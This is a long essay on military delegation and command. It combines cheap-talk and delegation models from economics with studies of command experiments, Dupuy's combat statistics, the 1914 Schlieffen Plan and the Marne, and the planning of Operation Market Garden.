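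Boyd's 1987 briefing, *An Organic Design for Command and Control*, lists the effects he wanted to produce in an enemy. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, points out that the list runs in order of severity, from uncertainty and doubt through confusion and fear to panic and chaos. Delegation can help produce these effects because units that already share an understanding of the battle do not have to stop for instructions. Boyd wanted to replace the phrase "command and control" with "leadership and appreciation".

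According to Price, tempo-based thinking has dominated American and Western ideas about war, but much of it takes little from Boyd beyond the loop. Polk's *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, a study for the US Army, found that most of the American services had borrowed the loop's four steps only as a description of how command works, and that only the Marine Corps had accepted the whole theory. Boyd argued from historical examples and did not measure tempo. His argument also depends on the quick decisions being good ones. Steinmetz's quick decision at Spicheren disrupted the plans of Moltke, his own side's chief of staff. An enemy in a strong position also may not need to respond to every move.

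### A model of delegation with numbers

Economists have studied the same choice in firms. In the standard model, a subordinate knows the situation and the superior does not, but their goals differ slightly. Wouter Dessein used this model in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) to study when the superior should delegate the decision.

Suppose the situation is a number θ between 0 and 1, such as the best crossing point along a kilometre of river, with every value equally likely. The superior wants the battalion to cross at θ. The subordinate wants to cross at θ + *b*, perhaps because it is closer to his supplies. The superior's loss is the square of the distance between the actual crossing point and θ, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

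If the superior gives a fixed order, his best choice is the middle, 0.5, and his average loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12 or about 0.083. If he delegates, the subordinate crosses at θ + *b* and the loss is always *b*². Delegation therefore beats the fixed order whenever *b* is below the square root of 1/12, about 0.29, so a superior who knows nothing about the river does better to delegate even to someone whose choice will be off by a quarter of its length.

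The superior could instead ask for a report and then give an order. But the subordinate knows the report will influence the order, so if the superior believed every report, the subordinate would report θ + *b*. A superior who expected this would subtract *b*, and the subordinate would then exaggerate more. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that this makes precise reports impossible, and that the subordinate can credibly say only which of a few intervals contains θ. A subordinate exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between reporting either one, and Wolitzky (2024) derives this condition, which determines the intervals, in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT.

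*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting formulas. Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, and there can be *N* intervals only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. When *b* is 0.1, at most two intervals are possible, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The subordinate reports which interval contains the best place to cross, and the superior orders a crossing at its midpoint, 0.15 or 0.65. A subordinate who finds that the best place is exactly 0.3 would like to cross at 0.4, which is 0.25 from either order, so he has no reason to prefer one report to the other.

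An interval of length *L* adds *L*³/12 to the average loss. With intervals of length 0.3 and 0.7, the average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, which is about three times the 0.010 that the superior loses by delegating.

For any number of intervals the loss comes to

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

With two or more intervals, the second term alone is at least *b*², so the superior in this model does better to delegate whenever reports carry any information. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, restate this result of Dessein's and add that for small disagreements the loss is about *b*/3 after a report and *b*² under delegation. The loss after a report is therefore largest relative to the loss under delegation when the superior and subordinate nearly agree.

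The superior can do better still by setting a limit. If he lets the subordinate cross anywhere up to 1 − *b*, the average loss falls to *b*² − 4*b*³/3. The limit matters only when θ is near the top of the range, where it stops the subordinate from overshooting. The ban on advancing past the ridge in the river-crossing example works the same way, since the subordinate is free to act within a boundary that the superior sets beforehand.

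| Disagreement *b* | Fixed order | Order after a report | Delegation | Delegation with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0833 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.0833 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 0.10 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

When *b* is 0.3, the subordinate's reports are worthless and full delegation is worse than a fixed order. Delegation with a limit is still better than either, and remains so until *b* reaches 0.5.

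Many armies let a subordinate propose a course of action but keep the right to refuse it. In Dessein's analysis, this veto usually leaves the superior worse off than full delegation would, unless the two sides disagree very strongly. Kolotilin and colleagues studied a superior who rules out some options in advance and then makes the final choice among the rest. This works better than full delegation once *b*, the difference between the two sides' preferences, is above about 0.197, because having fewer options gives the subordinate less reason to distort his report.

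### What the model leaves out

In the model, delegation works better only because the subordinate slants his reports, a reason that soldiers seldom give. Reports in the model arrive instantly and take no effort, and the superior can read any amount of detail. If the subordinate reported honestly, the superior would lose nothing by deciding everything himself.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people often revealed more than Crawford and Sobel's solution predicts, and the language models they tested revealed more still. The figure of 0.031 may therefore understate how well reporting works. It could also be an overstatement, because the same game has other solutions, including one in which the subordinate says nothing useful and the superior ignores him. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that delegation avoids this risk because it has only one solution.

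Whether delegation works better also depends on the kind of decision. In the model, the subordinate exaggerates because the superior can always adjust a recommendation slightly. Many military decisions are closer to yes or no, such as whether to launch an attack tonight. *Accept or Reject* analyses such choices and finds that a superior with no information of his own gets the same outcome from an informative report as from delegation.

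To add delay to the model, suppose that the best crossing point drifts at random as the river rises and the enemy moves, so that the average squared error of a report grows by 0.005 (an invented figure) for every hour of its age. An order based on an honest report *t* hours old then loses 0.005*t*. A subordinate with a *b* of 0.1 loses 0.010 if left to himself, so delegation is better once the round trip takes more than two hours. This is much closer to the argument that German officers made, and it also fits their debate about radio between the wars.

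Misunderstanding does more damage when a subordinate decides than when he only reports, because an officer who has misread the purpose of the crossing can still describe the river correctly. Even a subordinate who shares his superior's aims can misread the intent. If his misreadings average out to zero and have an average square of *s*², delegation loses *b*² + *s*². With *b* at 0.1 and *s* at 0.2, the loss is 0.05 instead of 0.01. The Prussian war games and staff rides make sense in these terms, because they gave officers a common way of judging a situation and so kept both *b* and *s* small. Sigg's ambitious generals had a large *b*, and clearer orders would not have reduced it.

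### When units have to work together

The argument so far concerns one subordinate making one decision. Normal tacticians such as Scherff and Boguslawski worried that many subordinates could each decide sensibly and still end up scattered. Their worry seems to imply that the more units depend on one another, the more a central headquarters should control them.

*When does coordination require centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) concludes that decentralization can be better even when coordination matters far more than adapting to local conditions. The paper models a firm with several divisions, whose managers each know their own local conditions and care most about their own results. Each division's decision has to suit both its local conditions and the other divisions' decisions. Either headquarters decides for everyone after hearing from the managers, or the managers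 talk to each other and decide for themselves. As coordination becomes more important, managers tell each other more and tell headquarters less.

Delegation may work better because it can give commanders a reason to share accurate information. Suppose two neighbouring battalions each want a defensive line that suits their own ground, but both suffer if a gap opens between them. If brigade draws the line and cares mainly about the gap, it gives little weight to either battalion's ground, so each commander exaggerates his difficulties to be heard. If the commanders draw the line themselves and both fear the gap, each wants the other to know where he really intends to stand. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), a plain-language account of the research, contrasts this argument with the demand after the attacks of September 2001 for a single director over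 the American intelligence agencies.

The result is only that decentralization can work better than centralization. Managers in the model tell an independent headquarters more than they tell each other, so headquarters can know more about local circumstances than the managers do, although it observes nothing itself. Alonso and colleagues also make a case for putting one division in charge of the others when it has more private information than they do, the managers are not too partial to their own divisions, and the need for coordination is great. The German defensive doctrine of 1916–17 similarly put reinforcements under the battalion commander already at the front.

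The managers can also always talk to each other, but two battalions separated by a wood, with their radios jammed, need a boundary or timetable set in advance. Even an army that delegates freely therefore has a reason to plan in detail.

### Experiments on command

To measure the effect of delegation, a researcher would give many similar units the same training and equipment, send them over the same ground against the same opponent, and randomly choose which ones receive mission orders. None of the best-known attempts to measure command in war comes close to this design.

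The most controlled of them used ELICIT, a computer exercise developed by American command researchers. In the usual version, seventeen players try to work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. Each player receives a few short facts, which are not enough to solve the problem alone. The experimenter decides who may send information to whom. In a hierarchy, players pass facts up through team leaders to a coordinator, while in what the researchers call an "edge" organization, anyone can share with anyone.

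ELICIT can also run with software agents in place of people. Alberts (2019), in *Introduction to ELICIT*, lists what the experimenter sets for each agent. The settings include its memory and speed, its willingness to share and to look for information, the delay attached to each action, and how many facts it must see before it tries to identify the attack. Marco Manso, a Portuguese member of a NATO research group, used such agents to compare several ways of organizing command. The more networked organizations shared more information, understood the situation better and synchronized their own actions more. To his surprise, they were not the most efficient. An arrangement called "Coordinated C2" got the most for the effort spent, and it sits in the middle of NATO's scale, between units that ignore each other and units that share everything. (C2 stands for command and control.)

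The finding about efficiency deserves more weight than the finding about sharing. If an experimenter sets agents to share information and opens more channels between them, we would expect more information to spread. It was less obvious in advance that the sharing could take more effort than it was worth.

Manso's runs fed into a larger project by NATO's SAS-085 research group, reported in the *SAS-085 Final Report on C2 Agility*. Researchers in Canada, Italy, Portugal, Britain and the United States ran experiments on four simulation platforms, including ELICIT with agents, to test whether more networked forms of command coped better when circumstances changed. The group also studied real events, and its *SAS-085 Final Report on C2 Agility Annex B Case Study Notes* covers the Rwandan genocide and the 2007 cyber attack on Estonia.

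The group called agility a critical capability that NATO should pursue with some urgency. It used the word to mean, above all, the ability to change from one approach to another. A force has to notice that circumstances have changed, know which approach now suits them, and be able to switch. The group did not conclude that armies should always delegate. *C2 Approaches*, a paper on the same experiments, starts from the observation that different organizations have succeeded with different approaches in different conditions.

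NATO also described its evidence as "substantially validating" its model, which is too strong. The case studies were retrospective, so the researchers knew how each event had turned out when they judged how agile the participants had been. The simulations hold training, equipment and terrain constant, because software agents have none of them, but they do not isolate delegation. NATO's approaches differ in who may decide, who may talk to whom and who has which information, and all three usually change together. A networked team may therefore do well because it has more information rather than because it is free to decide. Nobody in ELICIT is tired or under fire, and the task is to solve a puzzle, whereas the hard part for a company commander is often getting frightened people to act on the answer.

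### Grauer's comparison of armies

The political scientist Ryan Grauer studied real battles. In *Commanding Military Power* (2016), he argues that some armed forces are stronger than others because they are better organized to perceive what is happening on the battlefield and respond quickly and accurately. His command structure theory borrows from contingency theory, a school of research on organizations which holds that the best structure depends on the conditions in which an organization works.

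One of Grauer's examples is the battle of Liaoyang in 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War. The Russian commander, Alexei Kuropatkin, had the larger army and prepared positions, but he overestimated the Japanese force and retreated. In *How Organization Theorists Help Explain Military Power*, Grauer (2017) writes that the ability to manage information also affected fighting strength in the Mongol conquests, the Second World War, the Chinese Civil War, the Korean War and the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

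An essay for the Australian Army Research Centre uses Grauer's work in a thought experiment in which two armies of identical size and equipment fight. In theory neither should win, but in practice one does, and the essay attributes this to uncertainty. The thought experiment doesn't show how much of the result comes from the way each army handles uncertainty and how much comes from luck. Separating the two would require seeing the same armies fight repeatedly.

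Grauer weighs his theory against rival explanations based on the numbers and quality of troops, technology, and "force employment", meaning the tactics and doctrine an army uses. In his chapter on the United Nations forces in Korea, he goes through these alternatives before he turns to command structure. This is a better attempt at isolating the cause than SAS-085's case studies, but some of the alternatives are hard to separate from the theory. Modern tactics require troops to spread out and use cover, and dispersed troops need junior leaders who can decide for themselves. An army that uses these tactics well has therefore probably trained its lieutenants to act independently, which makes it hard to tell whether a victory came from the tactics or from the lieutenants' independence.

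Grauer's theory also covers more than delegation. Kuropatkin's false picture of the enemy would have hurt him under any style of command. An army might perceive and respond quickly because its captains are free to act, or because it has excellent communications and a commander who answers within minutes. Both cases would support Grauer's theory, but only the first would support mission command.

### Dupuy and the German soldier

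The numbers that admirers of the German army quote most often come from Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and historian. The British journalist and historian Max Hastings popularised them in a 1985 *Washington Post* article. The Dupuy Institute's *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army* (2020) reprints the main claim that, man for man, German ground troops inflicted casualties on the British and Americans "at about a 50 percent higher rate than they incurred". Dupuy said this held in attack and defence, in victory and defeat, and whether or not the Germans had more men locally.

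Besides counting casualties, Trevor Dupuy used records of Second World War engagements to estimate each side's combat power from its numbers and weapons, adjusting for factors such as terrain, weather and whether the troops were attacking or defending. He then compared the actual result with the one his formula predicted, and called the ratio between them the relative combat effectiveness value. He estimated that the Germans averaged roughly 1.2 against the Western Allies, meaning they did as well as the formula would predict for a force with 1.2 times their strength.

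The method accounts for terrain and equipment, at least as well as Dupuy's formula does. The leftover combines the effects of everything he left out of the formula (training, experience, morale, staff work, leadership and the style of orders) with any errors in the formula itself.

In *Technology And The Human Factor In War*, an essay the Dupuy Institute put online in 2018, Dupuy argued from casualty statistics that Northern and Southern soldiers in the American Civil War were virtually equal in quality. He therefore credited every important victory to larger numbers or better generals. For the Second World War, he attributed a similar advantage that numbers didn't explain to a difference between the armies as a whole. Either interpretation may be right, but the calculations can't show whether such an advantage came from the generals or the whole army.

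John Sloan Brown, an American officer and historian, criticized Dupuy's estimates in the journal *Military Affairs* in 1986. Among other objections, he said the sample matched ordinary American divisions against too many of Germany's best armoured and motorized ones. Dupuy defended his model in the same journal, and they argued into the following year. If Brown was right about the sample, part of the estimated German advantage comes from the choice of divisions.

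Casualties inflicted per man can also be a misleading measure. Suppose 1,000 Germans fight 2,000 Americans and each side loses 100 men. The Germans have inflicted ten casualties for every hundred of their own soldiers and the Americans only five, so the Germans look twice as effective. Skill may explain some of the difference, but the larger force also offers more targets and may not have had room to use all its rifles. Dupuy partly answers this objection by stating that the German advantage persisted when the Germans had superior numbers.

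Even if the 50 per cent figure is correct, there is little reason to credit it to Auftragstaktik. The German army also differed from its opponents in its training, its staff system and, by 1943, its combat experience, and Dupuy's formula does not separate these from its style of command. Sigg's findings about junior officers in the same war are another reason for doubt.

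## Did the Schlieffen Plan fail because it was too rigid?

Historians can learn more about command from a single campaign than from Dupuy's averages, because they can see which part of the campaign broke down and when. The failure people most often blame on a rigid plan is Germany's invasion of France in August 1914, which ended five weeks later in a retreat from the river Marne. The plan is named after Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff from 1891 to the end of 1905. Petersen (2008), in *The Schlieffen War Plan*, a thesis for the US Marine Corps staff college, calls it a "simple, flexible strategic concept" in one place and "an inflexible course of action" in another. Each description fits part of what the Germans did.

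### What Schlieffen proposed and what Moltke changed

*The Schlieffen Plan* (1905) is the memorandum that Schlieffen himself headed "War against France". He thought the line of French fortresses from Belfort to Verdun was almost impossible to take from the front, so most of the German army would go around it, through Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, and wheel left into northern France. If the French fell back behind the Marne or the Seine, the right wing would march around the far side of Paris and push them east against their own fortresses and the Swiss border.

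Schlieffen assigned 23 army corps and 12½ reserve corps to the great wheel and left another five corps near Metz to hold French troops in the east, for a total of 40½. (A corps normally had two divisions.) He then added at least eight corps that did not exist, which the army would form from replacement battalions and reservists after mobilization. Of the 33½ corps he wanted for the advance on Paris and the rivers to its north-east, seven would march around the city and six of the new ones would besiege it. He warned that, whatever the preparations, the army would find itself "too weak to continue operations in this direction", and he called the eight extra corps the least that duty required.

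The memorandum contains no timetable. Schlieffen wrote that it was "absolutely uncertain" where the French would fight, and he discussed what to do if they held one river line, withdrew to the next or attacked. In the most rigid passage, near the end, he advised the Germans to "alter their operational plan as little as possible" if the French invaded Germany, because the threat to Paris would soon force the French to return. This advice relied on a prediction about the enemy, which he could have made without detailed planning.

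Schlieffen's successor was Helmuth von Moltke the younger, nephew of the field marshal. Moltke decided not to invade the Netherlands, partly so that Germany could keep importing goods through a neutral country. The First and Second Armies, with nearly 600,000 men, therefore had to pass through a gap 19 kilometres wide beside the Belgian fortress of Liège, and they needed the railways there intact. The General Staff planned to seize Liège by surprise on the eleventh day of mobilization and later brought the date forward to the fifth. This made the plan more tightly coupled, since a failure at Liège would have held up both armies.

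Moltke put more troops on the left wing than Schlieffen had planned, and he attacked France while Germany was also at war with Russia. Terence Holmes, whose reading of Clausewitz stresses planning, compared the army Schlieffen had specified with the one Moltke used.

| | Memorandum | 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Corps in the west | 48½ | 34 |
| Front-line troops in the west | 1,360,000 | 970,000 |
| Corps for the advance on the Paris–Verdun line | 33½ | 22 |
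| Active (non-reserve) corps among these | 25 | 15 |

### Was it a war plan at all?

After the war, retired General Staff officers argued that Schlieffen had left a winning plan and Moltke had ruined it. General Hermann von Kuhl, one of these officers, wrote in 1920 that the plan "inevitably would have led to victory" if the army had kept to it. *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014), an international essay collection, describes how the German archives protected this story by restricting access to the files. In 1934 the archives' director refused to publish a later memorandum by Schlieffen because it would damage Germany's position on war guilt. The historian Gerhard Ritter published the 1905 text in 1956 and judged it a disaster for German politics. Admirers and critics still agreed that the 1905 text had been Germany's war plan.

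In 1999 Terence Zuber, a historian and former US Army major, argued that Schlieffen had written his memorandum to make the case for a much larger army, not as a war plan. He pointed out that it dealt with a war against France alone and left East Prussia undefended, although German intelligence in 1906 thought Russia could still send about 25 divisions against Germany. It also required 96 divisions, but only 72 existed in 1906 and only 68 went west in 1914. Zuber drew the rest of his evidence from Schlieffen's exercises. In the last of these, a war game in late 1905, the Germans defended against both France and Russia and won by counterattacking near their own railways.

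Holmes accepted that the memorandum concerned a war with France alone but thought it was a real plan for that war. Russia had just lost to Japan and was in revolution, and the German deployment plan for 1905–06 sent the whole army west. Holmes also disputed that the missing divisions were imaginary. Schlieffen said openly that some units did not yet exist, and he expected to form them on mobilization, as Prussia had done in 1866. For a war on two fronts, Holmes argued, Schlieffen intended to wait for the French to attack and then counterattack. If so, Moltke's main mistake in 1914 was using Schlieffen's plan in the wrong war rather than carrying it out badly.

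Robert Foley put more weight on how Germany's position changed between 1905 and 1914. As Russia recovered, the General Staff had more reason to want a quick victory over France, and Foley found preparations for one in the staff rides that Zuber had used. The two men describe an exercise from the summer of 1905 differently. Schlieffen commanded the German side against three officers, who each tried a different French response. Zuber stresses that the Germans won by counterattacking, while Foley treats the exercise as a test of an invasion of France.

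Annika Mombauer objected that Zuber neglected the politics of 1914 and risked reviving the General Staff's excuses. Gerhard Gross introduced new documents, including excerpts from the pre-war deployment orders and copies of Schlieffen's papers that a German general had kept. He concluded from them that Schlieffen did seek a decisive envelopment on French soil, though less dogmatically than people had supposed. But he agreed with Zuber that the memorandum was not itself an operational plan.

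Remarks by two generals at the time are strong evidence against the idea that officers invented the plan in the 1920s. Karl von Wenninger, the Bavarian representative at headquarters, reported to Munich that the army was carrying out Schlieffen's operational plan without significant changes. On 10 September 1914 the war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, wrote in his diary that Schlieffen's notes had come to an end "and so have the wits of Moltke". Zuber still defends his thesis, but few specialists accept it. They mostly hold that Schlieffen's idea shaped German planning until 1914, and that the memorandum was a study of a possible campaign, not a set of orders. Most of the detail was in the deployment plans, which specified where the army was to assemble. Ehlert and colleagues print the surviving plans for 1893 to 1914.

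### The trains and the march

The German General Staff planned the army's assembly to the hour. According to figures in Ham's *War by train timetable*, the 1914 mobilization required 20,800 trains to carry 2,070,000 men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tonnes of material. France needed about 10,000 trains and Britain 1,000. The German deployment largely worked, and within three weeks of the declaration of war the right wing was fighting the French at Charleroi and the British at Mons.

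Conditions for a railway timetable were good. The trains ran on German track, under German control, and the enemy could do little to stop them. Railwaymen knew how many wagons a line could carry and how long a regiment took to get off the train. Most of the remaining friction was of a kind the staff had seen before and could allow for.

Beyond the border the troops walked, and their supplies had to follow from the railheads, the furthest points that trains could reach. Armies had become much harder to supply since the war of 1870. Van Creveld's *The wheel that broke* (2023), a chapter of *Supplying War*, gives the example of France, whose trained manpower grew from under 500,000 men in 1870 to more than four million in 1914. Book and Sword's review, *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* (2021), explains that the invaders could take most of their food from the countryside but depended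 on railways for shells, fuel and spare parts, which they could not forage.

Van Creveld found that the supply system worked better than its preparation gave reason to expect. He thought Schlieffen had behaved "like an ostrich" about supply, although Schlieffen correctly predicted some of the worst railway demolitions in Belgium. Moltke improved matters by creating motor transport companies. An army needed at least six trains a day, and these arrived even when three armies had to share one line. The trouble was getting the loads from the trains to the troops. Moltke had put more than one corps on each road from the start, and the horse-drawn columns could not keep up with the infantry.

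By early September the First Army was 140 kilometres beyond its railhead, and 60 per cent of its lorries had broken down. Brewminate, a history website, says the leading German divisions were as much as 100 miles (160 kilometres) beyond their railheads. David Stahel estimates that wagons supplying the armies on the German right wing needed a week for the round trip to a railhead 100 kilometres away. If so, only about a seventh of them could deliver on any given day. The horses pulling them were underfed and exhausted, and the men had marched about 500 kilometres in a month.

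Historians disagree about how much supply problems mattered in the Battle of the Marne. Petersen blames logistics for the failure of the whole plan, and Stahel says that the right-wing armies ran disastrously short of ammunition. Van Creveld, who studied this most closely, concluded that no German unit lost an engagement for lack of supplies. He admitted that his evidence was thin, because nobody knows how much the troops used or how much reached them. He also believed that even a German victory on the Marne would have achieved little, since the armies were too tired and too far from their railheads to pursue.

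### Kluck, Bülow and the gap between them

The Germans won nearly all the battles near the frontier in August, but the French and British retreated in good order. Moltke worried that his armies were taking so few prisoners. He issued general directives from Luxembourg and left his army commanders wide freedom, partly because he believed in it and partly because his telephone and telegraph links were poor. Orders took hours or days to arrive, and some never did.

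The right wing shrank as it advanced. Moltke sent two corps east to fight the Russians and used two more to besiege the fortresses of Antwerp and Maubeuge. Battle, heat and exhaustion took many more men. The First and Second Armies had 580,000 soldiers at the beginning of August and 372,000 when the battle of the Marne began.

On 2 September Moltke accepted that he could not march around Paris and ordered his armies to pass east of the city and drive the French away from it. Karl von Bülow's Second Army would lead, and Alexander von Kluck's First Army would follow behind and to one side to guard against an attack from Paris. But Kluck was already ahead of Bülow, so he would have had to halt and wait. Instead he kept going south-east after the retreating French, and on 3 September his troops became the first Germans to cross the Marne. He believed he was chasing a beaten enemy and did not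 know that a new French army, the Sixth, was assembling at Paris on his right.

On 5 September Kluck's subordinate General Hans von Gronau, who was guarding the army's flank with 24,000 men, discovered part of the French Sixth Army near the river Ourcq. Although heavily outnumbered, Gronau attacked at once and held the French for a day. Kluck pulled his other corps back across the Marne, a march of up to 130 kilometres in two days, and turned his whole army west to fight. He stopped the French, but the move opened a gap of about 50 kilometres between his army and Bülow's. French airmen saw the gap, and the French Fifth Army and the small British army began to advance into it. The British outnumbered the Germans there by ten to one but took three days to cover 40 kilometres.

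Moltke no longer knew what was happening. On 8 September he sent his intelligence officer, Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, to tour the armies by car. He gave Hentsch only spoken instructions, which apparently included authority to order a retreat. Hentsch found the armies further east in good condition. At Second Army headquarters, Bülow told him that his force, down from 260,000 men to 154,000, was reduced to "cinders". They agreed that the First and Second Armies would have to withdraw once the enemy crossed the Marne in strength.

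Bülow ordered his retreat the next morning without knowing what Kluck would do. Hentsch reached Kluck's headquarters at half past eleven and spoke to Kuhl, the chief of staff, who later called Schlieffen's plan a certain victory. One of Kluck's generals had just broken through the French in front of him, and Paris was 50 kilometres away. Kuhl was stunned, but he agreed to retreat because Bülow was leaving and he saw no other choice. Many German officers thought the order foolish, and people still argue over whether the retreat was necessary. But a local success against the Sixth Army would not have closed the gap.

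Hentsch resembled van Creveld's "directed telescope", but Moltke did not send him until the fourth day of fighting. Hentsch then had only hours to decide how to handle a situation that a commander in regular contact with his armies might have prevented.

### Joffre's second plan

The French commander, Joseph Joffre, began worse than Moltke. His Plan XVII, which was also mainly a scheme for assembling the army, led to costly attacks in Lorraine and the Ardennes. General Charles Lanrezac of the Fifth Army repeatedly warned him that the Germans were coming through Belgium in great strength. Joffre still believed that the main danger lay in the east until 24 August, when he gave up the offensive.

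Joffre then used the railways to move troops from Lorraine, where French fortresses made the front easier to hold, to the west behind the retreating line. A corps could reach the left flank in five or six days. The French had 17½ divisions facing the German right wing on 23 August and 41 by 6 September. Kluck's 128 battalions now faced 191 French and British ones, while the German Second and Third Armies had 134 battalions against 268.

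Joffre supervised his generals closely. He traveled from one headquarters to the next and dismissed more than thirty generals, including Lanrezac. On 5 September he visited the British commander, who had been thinking of withdrawing to the coast, and persuaded him to join the attack.

The idea for the attack came largely from Joffre's subordinates. Joseph Gallieni, the military governor of Paris, noticed Kluck's exposed flank on 3 September and sent the Sixth Army to look for it. Lanrezac's successor, Louis Franchet d'Espèrey, planned the joint attack. Joffre himself made the decisions that affected several armies at once: where the reinforcements went, when the retreat stopped, and on which day everyone attacked.

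### Detail, numbers or control?

Excessive detail is the weakest explanation for the German failure. The staff had planned the railway deployment in more detail than anything else, and it was the part that worked. The armies lost cohesion on the Marne, weeks after the last timetable had ended. Wenninger complained that Moltke's staff could only "turn the handle and run Schlieffen's film" and were helpless when the film jammed. But Moltke's order of 2 September abandoned the most famous part of Schlieffen's plan, the march around Paris.

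The plan was also rigid because, as the historian Holger Herwig points out, the generals who knew about it counted on victory within weeks and had no second plan if that did not happen. The General Staff had not shown it to the navy, the chancellor or the Austrians, so nobody outside the General Staff could point out its weaknesses. An adaptive plan would have included a response in case the French army retreated and avoided being surrounded. Moltke could have prepared one without planning the march in less detail.

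Lack of men and supplies explains much more of the failure than rigidity does. By Holmes's count, Moltke had 22 corps for a task to which Schlieffen had assigned 33½. Schlieffen's extra corps would probably not have saved the plan. John Keegan, a British military historian, calculated that a corps on the march filled 29 kilometres of road and could cover at most 32 kilometres in a day, so the tail of the column was still near its starting point when the head arrived. Trains could carry reinforcements only as far as the frontier, and from there they would have had to march along roads already full of troops. Keegan noted that in Schlieffen's scheme the extra corps simply appear at Paris. A more flexible plan would still have left the Germans with too few men to surround the French army, and without the roads to bring up more or the transport to feed them.

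Troop numbers do not fully explain why two neighbouring armies drifted 50 kilometres apart. The two corps that Moltke had sent east might have filled the gap, but somebody would still have had to notice it and order them in. The trouble here was too little central control, which counts against decentralization. Kluck turned on the army attacking his flank, and Bülow drew back his right wing when the French pressed it. Each had good reason to protect his own army, but together they widened the gap that forced both to retreat. The German official history concluded that giving commanders so much discretion had weakened coordination. The normal tacticians had seen the same danger in independent companies.

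A defender of mission command could reply that Kluck was not practising it. Moltke had told him to stay behind Bülow and guard the flank, and he went ahead, much as Steinmetz had done in 1870. The reply is partly convincing, but an army that delegates this much depends on generals who will hold back when ordered to, and the German regulations had encouraged them to act when in doubt. Moltke was also too far away to notice the disobedience in time. Gronau used his freedom well, and without his attack Kluck might have learned of the Sixth Army too late. Initiative helped the Germans inside the First Army but harmed them at the boundary between two armies, where neither commander could judge what the other needed.

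Joffre's success does not prove that closer control would have won the campaign for Germany. He was falling back towards his railways and telephones, while Moltke's armies were marching away from theirs. A German commander with Joffre's habits might have kept Kluck and Bülow together and avoided the retreat of 9 September. He would still have had only 22 corps, a supply line that depended on exhausted horses, and no way around Paris.

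## Why did Operation Market Garden fail?

In September 1944 the British field marshal Bernard Montgomery launched Operation Market Garden. Airborne troops, landing by parachute and glider, would seize a chain of bridges in the German-occupied Netherlands ("Market"), and an armoured column would drive over them and across the Rhine ("Garden"). The plan depended on eight crossings in a row, whereas the German march into Belgium in 1914 had depended on taking one place, Liège, on time. The column never reached the last bridge, at Arnhem, and the Germans destroyed the British division that had landed there.

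### Seven days of planning

Montgomery wanted to cross the Rhine before the retreating Germans could recover, and then capture the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. *Operation MARKET-GARDEN*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, sets out the plan. The American 101st Airborne Division would take the bridges around Eindhoven, including one at Son. The American 82nd would take the bridges over the Maas at Grave and the Waal at Nijmegen. The British 1st Airborne Division, with a Polish brigade to follow, would take the bridge over the Lower Rhine at Arnhem. General Brian Horrocks's XXX Corps would start about 20 kilometres south of Eindhoven, reach Arnhem by the end of the fourth day, and go on to the IJsselmeer, 160 kilometres from its starting point. The corps would have to cross three large rivers, two small ones and three canals on the way to Arnhem.

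Wet ground and drainage ditches kept vehicles on the roads, and only one main road ran in the right direction. Horrocks meant to send 20,000 vehicles up it in sixty hours, two abreast, with no return traffic. That works out to one vehicle every 22 seconds in each lane, so an hour's stoppage would leave more than 300 waiting. He sounded confident at the briefing, but in private he asked how long the airborne troops could hold out.

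Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, approved the operation on 10 September, and it began on the 17th. Staffs had a week to plan it, compared with weeks or months for most earlier airborne landings, though they could borrow from the plan for Comet, a smaller version of the same operation. The Allies chose to hurry because each day of delay gave the Germans more time to reorganise. When Montgomery complained that supply shortages would delay him until the 23rd at the earliest, Eisenhower promised him a thousand tons a day. According to the official history, an attack two weeks earlier would have met roughly the weak defence the Allies expected.

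Commanders were also eager to use the airborne army. In *The Decision To Launch Operation MARKET-GARDEN*, the official historian Charles MacDonald compares the idle troops in England to "coins burning holes in SHAEF's pocket" (SHAEF was Eisenhower's headquarters). Planners had already considered eighteen operations for them, but in most cases ground forces were about to overrun the target. Approving Market Garden meant delaying the clearance of the river approaches to Antwerp, a port the Allies badly needed.

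The Allies had enough transport aircraft to carry about half of the airborne troops at once. The division commanders asked for more than one flight on the first day so all their men would arrive before the Germans could react. The air commanders objected. According to the RAF Museum's *The Royal Air Force and Operation Market Garden*, there was too little daylight for two flights and too little time for repairs between them, and tired crews would make mistakes. General Lewis Brereton, who commanded the airborne army, sided with the air commanders and chose one flight a day, which spread the landings over at least three days.

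The British had wanted to land close to the bridge at Arnhem, on both sides of the river. They accepted landing zones on only one side, 10 to 13 kilometres away, because of anti-aircraft guns, buildings and ground that seemed too boggy. The leading troops would need hours to walk to the bridge, and others would have to stay behind to guard the zones for the next day's landings.

### What the planners knew about German tanks

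In the best-known story about Arnhem, Major Brian Urquhart, an intelligence officer, shows his general photographs of German tanks near the city and loses his post. In *Arnhem*, a study for the RAF's historical branch, Ritchie (2024) traced the photographs to a Spitfire flight on 12 September. A print that turned up in a Dutch university collection in 2014 shows tanks parked in a wood north of Arnhem, including models that front-line units no longer used. Ritchie concludes that the tanks probably belonged to a training regiment, which soon moved south to Son. They had left the wood by late on the afternoon of the flight and did not belong to the SS corps that later fought the British.

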